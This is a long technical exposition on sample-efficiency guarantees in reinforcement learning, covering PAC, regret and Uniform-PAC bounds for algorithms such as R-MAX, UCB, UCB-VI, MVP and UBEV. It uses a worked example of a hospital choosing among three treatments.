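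The user could instead choose a smaller ε, but the trial phase would then lose more cures. At ε = 0.01, the same calculation gives m = 95,750, so R-MAX gives the poor treatment to 95,750 patients and loses about 21,000 cures in the trial phase instead of about 840. Over a million patients, the looser tolerance is much better. It loses about 1,600 cures on average, including the expected loss from the 4% risk of choosing the second-best treatment for ever. Over a billion patients, that risk alone leads to an average loss of 750,000 cures, and the stricter tolerance is better. The limit on mistakes does not depend on the length of the run, but the best ε does, and the user has to choose ε before the run starts.

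### Easier problems and easier questions

R-MAX tries every treatment equally often, so it gives the poor treatment to many patients, although a few dozen would nearly always be enough to show that this treatment is worse. Much recent work on the output form aims to adapt the number of episodes to the problem, since many problems need far fewer than the minimax rate.

Kone and Jamieson use a lower bound for individual problems. To be sure of the best policy, a learner has to rule out every alternative version of the task in which a different policy would be best. They describe this as a game. The learner chooses how to explore, and an opponent chooses the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the truth under that exploration. Let Γ be the amount of evidence per episode that the learner can secure against the best opponent. Any learner that identifies the best policy with failure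 probability δ then needs at least

(1/Γ) × log(1/(2.4δ))

episodes on average. For the three treatments with δ = 0.05, the same kind of calculation gives about 10,000 patients. The best plan splits nearly all of them between the two good treatments, and only about 25 receive the poor one.

The plan also shows why a learner that keeps its losses low is not ideal for this purpose. It soon gives almost everybody the treatment that seems best, so it collects evidence about the runner-up very slowly. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to use them equally often. In 2022, Andrew Wagenmaker and his co-authors proved more generally that no algorithm with good regret can be optimal for identifying the best policy on every individual problem.

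Earlier algorithms that adapted to the problem often had to go through every possible policy, which is impractical even for small tasks. The algorithm of Kone and Jamieson avoids this. In each episode it computes the best policy under its current estimates, then generates random versions of the task that are plausible given the data until it finds one in which that policy is not the best. It then explores in a way that helps distinguish this version from the current estimates. They prove that the number of episodes approaches the lower bound as δ tends to zero, provided that the task has a single best policy and rewards are normally distributed. The result therefore gives no guarantee for a moderate value such as δ = 0.05, although the algorithm did better than existing ones in their experiments.

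A learner can also save episodes by looking for a policy that is good enough rather than near-optimal. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, observe that a hospital often needs only a treatment plan at least as good as the standard of care, not the best one. The user sets a threshold μ₀, and the learner must output a policy with value at least μ₀ or report that none exists, and be right with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary PAC learner cannot do this directly. Its output is within ε of the optimum, but the user doesn't know the optimum in advance and so cannot tell which ε would guarantee a value of at least μ₀.

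Their algorithm separates finding a candidate from checking it. It first explores with a loose failure probability, such as one in three, until it has a promising policy. It then runs that policy alone, over and over, until the average reward is clearly above the threshold. If the check does not succeed within a set number of episodes, the learner goes back to exploring with a larger budget and a stricter failure probability. Only the check has to meet the user's δ, and the cost of checking one policy does not depend on how many others exist. When a good enough policy exists, the part of the cost that grows with log(1/δ) is therefore of order

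H²/(V* − μ₀)²

where V* is the value of the best policy. The numbers of states and actions do not appear in it, though they still affect the cost of finding a candidate.

Suppose that the standard of care cures 50% of patients and that the first candidate is the treatment that cures 60%. Checking it takes about 1,000 patients at δ = 0.05 and about 1,500 at δ = 0.0005. These figures would be the same if the hospital had started with three hundred treatments instead of three. The number of treatments does matter when the learner reports that no policy reaches the threshold, because it has to rule out all of them.

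The bound also grows steeply as the threshold approaches the best achievable value. Raising the threshold to 0.59 shrinks the gap V* − μ₀ from 0.10 to 0.01 and makes the leading term a hundred times larger. If the best policy has value exactly μ₀, every algorithm with this guarantee has an infinite expected running time, even when the task has only one state and one step.

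## Regret bounds: limiting the total loss

A regret bound limits the sum of the optimality gaps over the first T episodes. Every gap counts toward this sum, however small, so the hospital does not have to choose a tolerance ε, as it would for a PAC bound.

Regret is useful because a learner earns reward while it is still learning. In the treatment example, the patients who supply the data also need a cure, and regret includes the losses of every patient, even those that a PAC bound leaves out. As Chen and colleagues explain, regret also captures the loss from exploring too much, when the learner gives up reward on the actions it tries out, and from exploring too little, when it acts on poor estimates. It measures both losses in the same unit, which here is cures.

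In a bandit problem, regret has a simple form. If action a has gap Δ(a) and the learner picks it N(a) times in T rounds, then

R(T) = sum over all actions of Δ(a) × N(a)

To limit regret, it is therefore enough to limit how often the learner picks each inferior action.

### The upper confidence bound algorithm

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm is the optimistic rule from the treatment example. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced the principle in 1985. The algorithm gets its name from each action's score, the average reward plus the bonus, which is with high probability an upper limit on the action's true average reward.

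Chen and colleagues prove its regret bounds in a few lines. Write L for ln(T²/δ), so that the bonus after n tries is √(2L/n). They assume normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The average of n rewards then falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus with probability below δ/T², and it exceeds the true mean by more than the bonus equally rarely. Unless one of these errors occurs, two inequalities hold:

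score of action a ≤ (true mean of a) + 2√(2L/n)

score of the best action ≥ (true mean of the best action)

The learner picks action a only if its score is at least as high as that of the best action. This requires 2√(2L/n) to be at least Δ(a), which means that n is at most 8L/Δ(a)². After that many tries, the learner picks a again only because of a rare error. Such errors and the first try of each action add at most 2 to the average count. Multiplying by the gap and summing over the inferior actions gives the instance-dependent bound:

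expected R(T) ≤ 10 L × (sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior actions)

For a million patients and δ = 0.05, L is 30.6. The proof allows up to about 6,100 patients on the poor treatment and 613,000 on the second-best, and the bound is about 16,800 lost cures. The bound grows slowly, since doubling the number of patients adds only 1.4 to L.

For very small gaps, the bound becomes useless. A treatment with a gap of 0.0001 would contribute more than 3 million lost cures to it, although a hospital that gave this treatment to all million patients would lose only 100. The worst-case bound avoids this problem by treating small gaps separately. Choose a threshold g. All the actions with gaps below g together cost at most gT, however often the learner picks them. Each of the other actions costs at most about 8L/g, so the total is at most

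gT + 8AL/g + 2A

Choosing g = √(4AL/T) makes this 6√(ATL) + 2A, which is at most 8√(ATL). This is the bound that came to 76,700 lost cures for the three treatments.

The square root of T comes from the gap that causes the largest loss. By the 1/Δ² rule, a learner loses about 1/Δ while it detects a gap of Δ. If the gap is too small to detect within T rounds, the learner may lose up to TΔ. Both losses equal √T when Δ is 1/√T. Larger gaps lead to smaller losses because the learner detects them sooner, and smaller gaps do so even if the learner never detects them. For the three treatments and a million patients, the threshold g in the proof is 0.019, so the second-best treatment, whose gap is 0.02, is close to the worst case.

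No algorithm can improve on √(AT) regret for the hardest problems by more than a constant factor, and a refined version of the algorithm removes the extra logarithm from its bound. But the worst-case bound is of little use to this hospital, because giving everybody the second-best treatment would lose only 20,000 cures.

### What the algorithm loses in practice

The actual losses are much smaller than either bound. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, found a formula that predicts them. Their idea is that the learner always picks the action with the highest score, and that another try usually lowers this score by shrinking the bonus. The scores therefore stay nearly level. If the bonus is c/√n, the numbers of tries settle close to the values for which

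(true mean of a) + c/√(number of tries of a)

is the same for every action.

The usual choice is c = √(2 ln T), or 5.26 for a million patients. The common score for the three treatments is then 0.605. The best treatment reaches it with about 956,000 patients, the second-best with 43,000 and the poor one with 655. The predicted regret is about 990 cures. The table compares this with the average losses of R-MAX for the two tolerances considered earlier.

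| | Cures lost over 1 million patients | Cures lost over 1 billion patients |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX with ε = 0.05 | 1,600 | 751,000 |
| R-MAX with ε = 0.01 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| UCB | 990 | 2,240 |

UCB does better in both cases because it never makes a final choice and gives the poor treatment to far fewer patients. The hospital still needs a value of T to set the bonus, but a rough guess is good enough because the bonus depends on T only through its logarithm. Setting c for a billion patients when only a million arrive makes the bonus 22% larger.

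Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that the learner does not need T at all. Their algorithm, UCB1, uses the bonus √(2 ln t/n) in round t, so the bonus of an action grows slowly while the learner leaves it alone. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret after any number of rounds t is at most

8 ln t × (sum of 1/Δ(a)) + 4.3 × (sum of Δ(a))

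which is about 6,100 cures for the three treatments after a million patients. The proof follows the same lines as before. With this bonus, the probability of a misleading average is at most 1/t⁴ for any given number of tries. Allowing for all the possible numbers of tries of the two actions multiplies this by at most t² and a constant. The sum of 1/t² over all rounds is finite, so misleading averages cause only a bounded number of mistakes on average, even if the learner runs for ever.

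Auer and colleagues tested several rules on seven problems with two or ten actions, running each for 100,000 rounds and averaging over 100 runs. A rule that explores at random, with a probability proportional to 1/t, nearly always did best when tuned to the problem, but its performance dropped quickly otherwise. A version of UCB1 that estimates how much each action's rewards vary came close to the tuned rule without any tuning. It also did substantially better than plain UCB1 in almost every experiment, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

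### UCB-VI: optimism over several steps

When a task has several steps, the learner also has to plan how to reach the states it knows little about. Random exploration may take exponentially long. If only one sequence of ten choices among three actions leads to a state, random choices reach it about once in 59,000 episodes.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with an algorithm called upper confidence bound value iteration (UCB-VI). The learner counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. Before every episode it works backwards from the last step and computes, for each combination of state, action and step,

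Q = reward + (estimated average of the next state's optimistic value) + bonus

It caps Q at H, the maximum total reward in an episode, and assigns H to combinations it has never tried. The optimistic value of a state is its highest Q, and the learner takes the action with that Q. Because values pass from later steps to earlier ones, a bonus at step 10 also raises the Q of the actions at step 1 that lead there. The learner therefore seeks out unfamiliar states.

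Large enough bonuses ensure that, with high probability, the optimistic value of every state is at least its true optimal value. The gap in an episode then satisfies

Δ_k = (optimal value) − (value of π_k) ≤ (optimistic value) − (value of π_k)

This step removes the unknown optimal policy from the calculation. Both terms on the right describe the same policy π_k, once in the learner's model and once in reality, and they differ only because the model is wrong along the path that the policy takes. Chen and colleagues add up the differences at each step of the episode, which come from the bonus in the model, small errors in its transition probabilities, and the randomness of the next state. The randomness largely cancels out over many episodes. The learner chose the bonuses to cover the errors in the transition probabilities, so these errors add up to about as much as the bonuses once the optimistic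 values are close to the true ones. The regret is therefore at most the sum of all the bonuses that the learner meets, up to a constant factor and smaller terms.

Each visit to a combination of state and action reduces its bonus, so the learner cannot keep meeting large bonuses. As with R-MAX, the learner gains information from a bad episode.

### Why the square root of SAH³T

The last step is to add up the bonuses over T episodes (many papers write K instead of T). The calculation below omits logarithms and constants.

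The simplest bonus is H/√n, because the value of the next state is somewhere between 0 and H. A combination that the learner visits N times contributes H(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N), or about 2H√N. There are TH visits in total and SAH combinations. The sum is largest when the learner spreads its visits evenly, with T/(SA) for each combination. The total is then about

SAH × H√(T/(SA)) = √(SAH⁴T)

This bound has one factor of √H too many, because a bonus of H/√n allows for the worst possible uncertainty at every step. A better bonus is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the next state's value. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) splits the sum of these bonuses into two parts:

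sum of √(V/n) ≤ √(sum of 1/n) × √(sum of V)

For each combination, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows logarithmically, so the first sum is about SAH, ignoring the logarithm. The second sum depends on how much variance a single episode can have.

The variances at the H steps of an episode add up to at most H² on average, whereas bounding each step separately by H² would give H³. A forecast of the episode's total reward, updated after every step, starts at the value of the policy and ends at the reward actually earned. Each update is zero on average, whatever happened before, so the updates are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the total reward. That reward is between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H².

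In the task where the learner has a 1/H chance of dropping out at each step, for example, dropping out loses it at most H in reward. The variance at each step is therefore at most about (1/H) × H² = H, and the total over H steps is at most H². The total stays within this limit because an episode can include one large deviation from the expected return or many small ones, but not a large one at every step.

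Over T episodes, the second sum is at most TH², so the total of the bonuses is about

√(SAH) × √(TH²) = √(SAH³T)

For 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps per episode and a million episodes, this bound is about 61,000, compared with 137,000 for the simpler bonus and a maximum possible loss of 5 million. UCRL2, an earlier optimistic algorithm, builds confidence regions for all the transition probabilities. According to Chen and colleagues, its regret bound for tasks of this kind is at least √(H²S) times the optimal bound, a factor of about 16 here.

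The learner does not know the variance V, so it estimates V from its data. Azar and colleagues had to enlarge the bonus to allow for errors in this estimate, and Chen and colleagues use a simpler version. The original result was for tasks whose transition probabilities are the same at every step, which lets the learner pool its data across steps and lowers the regret by another factor of √H.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below √(SAH³T) on the hardest tasks, apart from constants and logarithms. This follows from applying the coin-tossing argument for PAC bounds in reverse. A learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to detect a gap of ε, so in T episodes it cannot detect a gap smaller than about √(SAH³/T). Chen and colleagues build tasks with gaps of this size, on which the learner loses an average of a fixed fraction of the gap per episode, for a total of about √(SAH³T) over T episodes.

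### MVP: the same rate from the first episode

The proof for UCB-VI establishes this rate only after a long burn-in period. The learner uses the same data to estimate the transition probabilities and the optimistic values, so errors in one may reinforce errors in the other. To avoid this problem, the proof replaces the optimistic values with the true optimal values, which do not depend on the data. The difference between the two sets of values is negligible only late in the run.

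Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed the burn-in with a modified version of MVP, which updates its estimates only when a visit count reaches a power of two. If the schedule of these updates were fixed in advance, the transition estimates for step 3 would come only from data collected at step 3, and the optimistic values for step 4 would come only from later steps, so the two would be independent. The real schedule depends on the data, so the proof covers every possible schedule at once. This introduces a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of schedules. That logarithm would grow in proportion to T if the learner updated after every episode, but with updates at powers of two it grows only like SAH times the square of log T.

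Infrequent updates are also useful in practice, for example in a hospital that has to retrain its staff for each new protocol. In the example with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, MVP changes its policy at most 3,000 times in a million episodes, whereas UCB-VI may change it after every episode. However, nobody has shown that UCB-VI needs its long burn-in, which may come from the proof and not from the algorithm.

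MVP's optimality also leaves out logarithms. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the bound out as

√(SAH³T × ln⁵(SAHT/δ))

or HT if that is smaller. HT is the most that any learner can lose, so the bound is informative only when the square root is smaller. In the same example, with δ = 0.05 and a constant factor of 1, this takes about 3.7 billion episodes. The algorithm itself may learn far sooner than its bound guarantees.

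### A few severe errors or many slight ones

Of the 990 cures that UCB loses over a million patients, about 860 come from the 43,000 patients who received the second-best treatment and 130 from the 655 who received the poor one. A learner that gave the poor treatment to 4,950 patients and the best to everyone else would have the same regret. A regret bound therefore does not distinguish between these two learners, although the second gives the poor treatment to more than seven times as many patients.

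A defender of regret could reply that the reward should already reflect what matters. If failure on the poor treatment is worse than other failures, the hospital should give it a lower reward, which widens the gap. This answers the objection when outcomes differ in severity, but not when the hospital wants to spread the risk evenly among its patients.

The timing of the errors does not affect the total either. Liu and colleagues point out that a regret bound allows the learner to follow an arbitrarily bad policy at any particular time. If the bound grows with T, the learner can keep making errors forever. Dann and colleagues note that even a learner with an optimal regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

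### Why optimistic learners keep retrying bad actions

Standard optimistic algorithms do exactly this. Consider UCB1, with its bonus of √(2 ln t/n), and the poor treatment, with its gap of 0.20. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the averages equal the true cure rates and that the best treatment's own bonus is negligible. The learner then gives the poor treatment whenever its bonus exceeds the gap:

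√(2 ln t/n) > 0.20, which means n < 50 ln t

The right-hand side grows without limit, so the learner has to keep returning to the poor treatment. The learner has tried that treatment about 345 times by patient 1,000 and 691 times by patient 1,000,000. The formula of Han and colleagues, which also counts the best treatment's bonus, gives about 100 and 655 tries for the three-treatment problem. The early figure changes a lot because the best treatment's bonus is still large after 1,000 patients, but the number of tries keeps growing.

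The retries become rarer. Around patient t, the learner gives the poor treatment to about one in every t/50 patients, or one in 20 at t = 1,000 and one in 20,000 at t = 1,000,000. But each retry still adds the full gap of 0.20 to the regret, however much evidence the hospital has by then. Retries continue in tasks with several steps too. Dann and colleagues observe that algorithms such as UCRL2 and UCB-VI try every action in every state infinitely often because their bonus includes a logarithm of the number of episodes.

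The version that Chen and colleagues analyse uses a fixed T in the bonus, so an action's bonus does not grow while the action goes untried. For T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the same simplified calculation gives at most about 1,530 tries of the poor treatment. But the regret bound then covers only the first million patients. A hospital that wants to continue has to choose a larger T, which raises the bonus and leads the algorithm to try the poor treatment again.

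The logarithm arises because the learner has to keep testing treatments that look worse. Suppose it gives up on a treatment for good after n tries. There is a small chance that this treatment is the best one and its early patients were unlucky, and this chance shrinks roughly like e^(−cn) for some constant c. If this happens, the learner loses reward on every later patient, so its expected loss over T patients is roughly proportional to T e^(−cn). To keep this small as T grows, n has to grow at least as fast as (ln T)/c.

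Lai and Robbins turned this argument into a theorem. Any learner whose expected regret grows slowly on every problem must, in the long run, try each inferior action at least (ln t)/D times, where D measures how much evidence each try provides that the action is not the best. For the poor treatment, this is about 12 ln t, or 170 tries in a million patients. UCB1 needs about four times as many, and UCB2, a more complicated algorithm by Auer and colleagues, comes close to the minimum. A better algorithm can therefore make the retries rarer, but it cannot eliminate them and still keep expected regret low. The argument does not apply to a bound that is allowed to fail with probability δ, because such a bound does not have to hold in the rare unlucky runs.

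Learner 2, which gives the poor treatment to patients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, shows a simplified version of this behaviour. It makes about 1.4 ln t errors by patient t, compared with 50 ln t for UCB1 in the simplified calculation. Its regret is small, but it still gives the poor treatment to patient 524,288. For any tolerance below 0.20, N_ε is infinite for both Learner 2 and UCB1, so neither has a finite PAC bound at that tolerance.

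R-MAX with ε = 0.05 gives the poor treatment to 3,830 patients and then almost certainly stops. By the simplified calculation, UCB1 would reach the same number only after about 10³³ patients, far more than any hospital will treat. If the hospital cares about how many patients get the poor treatment, UCB1 is therefore better in practice, although its total is infinite in theory. If the hospital instead objects to giving anyone a treatment it has had good reason to reject for years, UCB1's retries are a defect. Dann and colleagues remove them by using a bonus that depends only on how often the learner has tried the action, not on how much time has passed.

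## Uniform-PAC: limiting mistakes at every accuracy at once

UCB1 keeps returning to the poor treatment, and R-MAX may settle on the second-best treatment and never reconsider. To rule out both kinds of behaviour, Dann and colleagues proposed a stricter guarantee along with their new bonus. They call an algorithm Uniform-PAC if, for a given δ,

with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ)) for all ε > 0 at once,

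where F is a polynomial. The user chooses δ but never has to choose a tolerance ε.

An algorithm could be (ε, δ)-PAC for each ε separately and still break at least one of its bounds in nearly every run, because different bounds may fail in different runs. If δ is 0.05 and the bounds for a hundred values of ε each fail independently with probability 0.05, all hundred hold in only 0.6% of runs. Uniform-PAC with the same δ requires the bounds for every ε to hold together in at least 95% of runs.

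In the treatment problem, Learners 1 and 2 fail this standard because each makes infinitely many mistakes at some tolerance. Learner 3 passes with δ = 0.05 because it always gives the best treatment in 95% of runs. The standard doesn't limit mistakes in the other 5%, so Learner 3 passes even though its expected regret grows linearly.

Dann and colleagues called Uniform-PAC the new "gold-standard" of guarantees for reinforcement learning. They argued that it implies convergence, PAC bounds and high-probability regret bounds, and that nothing is lost in converting a Uniform-PAC bound into a regret bound. They also argued that optimistic algorithms usually need little extra work to achieve it.

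### Convergence, PAC and regret from one bound

The proofs are short. Suppose that the mistake bounds hold in a run and, leaving out logarithms, have the form N_ε ≤ C/ε² for every ε.

*Convergence.* For any ε, N_ε is finite, so there is a last episode with a gap above ε, and every later gap is at most ε. Since this is true for every ε, the gap tends to zero. Q-learning's values converge with probability 1, whereas the uniform-PAC guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, but it also excludes very slow learners. For example, a learner whose gap in episode k is 1/log k has N_ε of about e^(1/ε), which grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε.

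A Uniform-PAC bound holds for all tolerances ε at once, so it gives a PAC bound for any particular ε. The hospital can therefore choose ε after the run has started, or change it later. With R-MAX, it had to choose between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 in advance by guessing how many patients would come.

*Regret.* A gap of 0.20 exceeds every tolerance between 0 and 0.20, so the range of tolerances that a gap exceeds is as long as the gap itself. Adding up these lengths over T episodes gives

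R(T) = ∫₀ᴴ (number of the first T episodes with a gap above ε) dε ≤ ∫₀ᴴ min(T, N_ε) dε

On the plot of the gap against the episode number, this measures the area under the curve in horizontal strips instead of vertical ones. Now split the integral at ε = √(C/T). Below this point the integrand is at most T, so this part is at most

T × √(C/T) = √(CT)

Above it the integrand is at most C/ε², whose integral is at most

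C / √(C/T) = √(CT)

Together, R(T) ≤ 2√(CT). For C = 100 and a million episodes, the split is at 0.01 and the regret is at most 20,000.

The regret bound holds for every T at once, because the mistake bounds do not depend on T. If the mistake bound also contains a term C₁/ε, the regret bound grows by only about C₁ times a logarithm. An algorithm with the best possible mistake bound, SAH³/ε², would have regret of at most about 2√(SAH³T), which is the minimax rate. A mistake bound for a single ε gives a much weaker regret bound, because it does not limit the regret from mistakes smaller than that ε.

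### Bonuses that depend on an action's own count

To see why standard optimistic algorithms are not Uniform-PAC, look only at the ε-mistakes in a run. Suppose that there have been m of them so far. Their gaps add up to more than mε. In an optimistic algorithm, the gaps are at most about as large as the bonuses that the learner meets. With a bonus of H/√n, the bonuses in any m episodes add up to at most about √(SAH⁴m), because visits in other episodes only make the counts larger and the bonuses smaller. It follows that

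mε ≤ √(SAH⁴m), and hence m ≤ SAH⁴/ε²

If the bonus also contains √(ln t), the right-hand side of the first inequality grows with the time of the latest mistake. Mistakes that are spread out over time can then continue forever, as UCB1's do. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) uses a more elaborate version of this argument for larger problems.

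The bonus should therefore depend on n, the number of times the action has been taken, and not on the time t. It also has to remain valid forever, since the learner never stops revising its estimates. A fixed multiple of 1/√n is too small for this. The average of n coin tosses is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, but if the tosses continue without end, the error sooner or later exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the size of these rare larger errors is proportional to √(ln ln n / n).

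Dann and colleagues describe a simple way to cover all counts. The bound for the average after n tries may fail with probability proportional to δ/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, and the resulting bonus shrinks like √(ln n / n). They use a smaller bonus, whose proof groups the counts into blocks that double in length, such as 1,024 to 2,047 tries. The averages within a block share much of their data, so one slightly wider bound covers them all. The bound for the jth block may fail with probability proportional to δ/j². After n tries the learner is in about block log₂ n, so the bonus shrinks like √(ln ln n / n). No bound that holds for all n at once can shrink faster. The quantity ln ln n grows slowly, from 1.9 after a thousand tries to 3.0 after a billion.

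One of the paper's reviewers at NIPS (2017), a machine-learning conference, objected that statisticians had long used this grouping technique, and that an alternative called the Laplace method gives narrower bounds except at huge counts. The constants support the second point. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the Laplace bound is about 30% narrower after a million tries, and the iterated-logarithm bound becomes narrower only after more than 10¹⁸. The Laplace bound grows with ln n, but it too depends only on the action's own count, as Uniform-PAC requires. The reviewer eventually accepted that the combination of known ideas was new and well executed.

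### UBEV

The algorithm of Dann and colleagues is called UBEV, for "upper bounding the expected next state value". Its only setting is δ. Like UCB-VI, it keeps counts for each combination of state, action and step and plans backwards before every episode. For a combination with n tries, it computes

φ = √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n)

Q = min(1, average reward + φ) + min(highest next value, average next value + (H − t)φ)

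where t is the current step and the next values are the optimistic values already computed for step t + 1. The bonus on the next value is H − t times as large as the bonus on the reward, because up to H − t further reward depends on where the learner lands. The two caps apply because a reward cannot exceed 1 and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it.

For 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and δ = 0.05, φ is 0.37 after 100 tries and 0.039 after 10,000. The learner adds φ five times at the first step, so the total bonus there falls from 1.87 to 0.20, compared with a maximum total reward of 5.

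For the three treatments, φ is the whole bonus. Suppose again that the averages equal the true cure rates and that the best treatment's own bonus has become negligible. The learner stops giving the poor treatment for good once its φ drops below 0.20, after about 260 patients have received it. It stops giving the second-best for good once its φ drops below 0.02, after about 29,100 patients. The total loss therefore levels off at about 630 cures, however many patients follow. The predicted loss of the standard UCB algorithm was 990 cures over a million patients and 2,240 over a billion.

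In general, Dann and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ε at once, the number of ε-mistakes is at most

(SAH⁴/ε²) × min(1 + εS²A, S)

up to constants and logarithms. For ε below 1/(S²A), which is 0.0033 in the example, this is H times the lower bound that they prove for any algorithm. For larger ε, the bound can contain an additional factor of S. With 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.5, the expression is 750,000 episodes. The actual guarantee is far weaker, because one version of the proof has a leading constant of 9,216, so the theorem is informative about growth rates and not about the needs of a particular hospital.

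The integral turns the mistake bound into a regret bound of order

H²√(SAT) + H²S³A²

The first term is larger than the minimax rate by a factor of √H, for the same reason as with UCB-VI's simplest bonus. The second term does not grow with T, but it is 225,000 in the example, and the first term exceeds it only after about 2.7 million episodes.

Dann and colleagues also tested UBEV on randomly generated problems with 3 actions, 10 steps per episode and 5, 50 or 200 states. Each combination of state, action and step led mostly to a few next states, and about 85% of the combinations gave no reward. The algorithms they compared it with included UCB-VI, UCRL2 and Delayed Q-learning. All the algorithms were given the rewards and had to learn only the transitions.

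UBEV learned significantly faster than a version of UCB-VI that was nearly identical except for its bonus, largely because UBEV's bonus grows more slowly. Over the experiment's 10 million episodes, the logarithm of the episode number in UCB-VI's bonus rises to 16, while the ln ln n in UBEV's stays below 2.8. Some of the other algorithms were too cautious to compare directly. Delayed Q-learning would not have changed its policy once in 10 million episodes, even with 5 states, so the experimenters cut its waiting periods to a thousandth of their proper length, which meant its guarantee no longer applied.

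The published plot shows a single run for each size, although runs with other random seeds gave similar results. Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the competing algorithms had performed at their best, since earlier work had found that one PAC algorithm improved when allowed to keep learning. The experiment is good evidence that smaller bonuses speed up learning, but it cannot confirm the Uniform-PAC property, which concerns an unlimited number of episodes.

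### Beyond tables of states

UBEV keeps a separate count for each state and action, so it is impractical when there are too many states to visit. Jiafan He and colleagues gave the first Uniform-PAC algorithms for problems in which d known numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The learner then estimates a limited set of weights, however many states there are.

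In the one-step version of this problem, the learner estimates the weights by regression on all past observations. Every observation carries information about every action, so no action has a count of its own, and the standard confidence bound again contains the logarithm of the total number of rounds. He and colleagues avoid this by sorting the observations into levels. A new observation goes into the first level l whose data leave an uncertainty of more than 2⁻ˡ about the chosen action. Each addition reduces the uncertainty, so a level can hold only a limited number of observations, and its confidence bound depends on l instead of the number of rounds. The learner computes an optimistic estimate from each level and uses the lowest, which is still an upper bound because all of them are.

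FLUTE, an algorithm for tasks with several steps, makes at most about d³H⁵/ε² mistakes. Integrating this bound over ε gives a regret bound √H times that of the comparable algorithm without the Uniform-PAC property. In the worst case, the number of levels FLUTE maintains grows with the number of episodes, and so does its computing time.

Wu, He and Gu (2023), in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, extended the method of levels to nonlinear models. They replace d with two measures of how rich the set of candidate models is. The first, d_K, is the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the whole set. The second, the eluder dimension d_E, is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the model's values at the earlier inputs never determine its value at the next. Both are of order d for linear models, so in the one-step problem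 the new bound of d_K d_E/ε² becomes the d²/ε² that He and colleagues had proved.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes that the value of every policy is linear in the features. Earlier methods for this setting required either a simulator that can return to a chosen state or impractical computations. Old data become misleading when the policy changes, because the rewards that followed an action depended on what the learner did next. The algorithm therefore fixes its choice in a state once it has explored that state well enough for the current accuracy level. From each episode it keeps only the data from the last step at which it was still exploring. Everything after that step followed fixed choices, so the data remain valid. The algorithm also requires that the current state and action fully determine the next state, although the starting state and the rewards may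 be random.

| Algorithm | Source | Main assumption | Bound on N_ε, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBEV | Dann and colleagues | Finite lists of states and actions | SAH⁴/ε² for small ε |
| FLUTE | He and colleagues | Rewards and transitions linear in d features | d³H⁵/ε² |
| F-UPAC-VTR | Wu and colleagues | Transitions from a known family of models | H³d_K d_E/ε² |
| Frozen Policy Iteration | Ke and colleagues | Values linear in d features, no randomness in transitions | d²H⁶/ε² |

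Some tasks have constraints, such as curing as many patients as possible while keeping side effects below a limit. A common approach alternates between adjusting the policy and adjusting a penalty for breaking the constraint, but existing theory for it gave only sublinear regret. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives the first Uniform-PAC bound for such tasks. In a small experiment, the standard methods kept oscillating and breaking the constraint, while the new one converged to optimal policies.

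Steier says the main remaining gap is kernel methods and models with very many parameters. Existing results for rich classes of models depend on a technical condition that users can rarely check, and he calls for guarantees whose assumptions users can confirm from the data.

Dann and colleagues also noted that their definition does not carry over directly to tasks that never reset, and called an extension highly desirable. A NIPS reviewer was not convinced that regret is hard to define for these tasks, and thought that something related to a concept in earlier work by Strehl and Littman could work.

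There still seems to be no Uniform-PAC theorem for tasks without resets. The closest result so far may be in *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025), which bounds the number of steps at which the learner's policy is more than ε below optimal in discounted tasks. For small ε, the bound matches the best possible rate up to logarithms, which no earlier algorithm had achieved without a simulator. However, a setting of the algorithm depends on ε, so the theorem covers only one tolerance chosen in advance. The user also has to set up the algorithm for either the mistake bound or a regret bound.

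### The timing of the remaining mistakes

Learner 4, whose last error comes at patient 900,000, makes 101 mistakes at every tolerance below 0.20 and none at higher tolerances, so N_ε never exceeds 4.04/ε². A learner that gave the poor treatment only to the first 101 patients would satisfy the same bound. Reordering the episodes of a run leaves every N_ε unchanged, so no condition on these counts can distinguish the two learners.

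The bound N_ε ≤ C/ε² holds for all ε exactly when the mth-largest gap is at most √(C/m) for every m. It does not limit when the large gaps occur. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows 10,000 mistakes. At most one in 100,000 of the first billion patients receives a treatment with a gap above 0.1, but the billionth patient may be one of them. The hospital also cannot tell how many mistakes are left, because it never observes the gaps.

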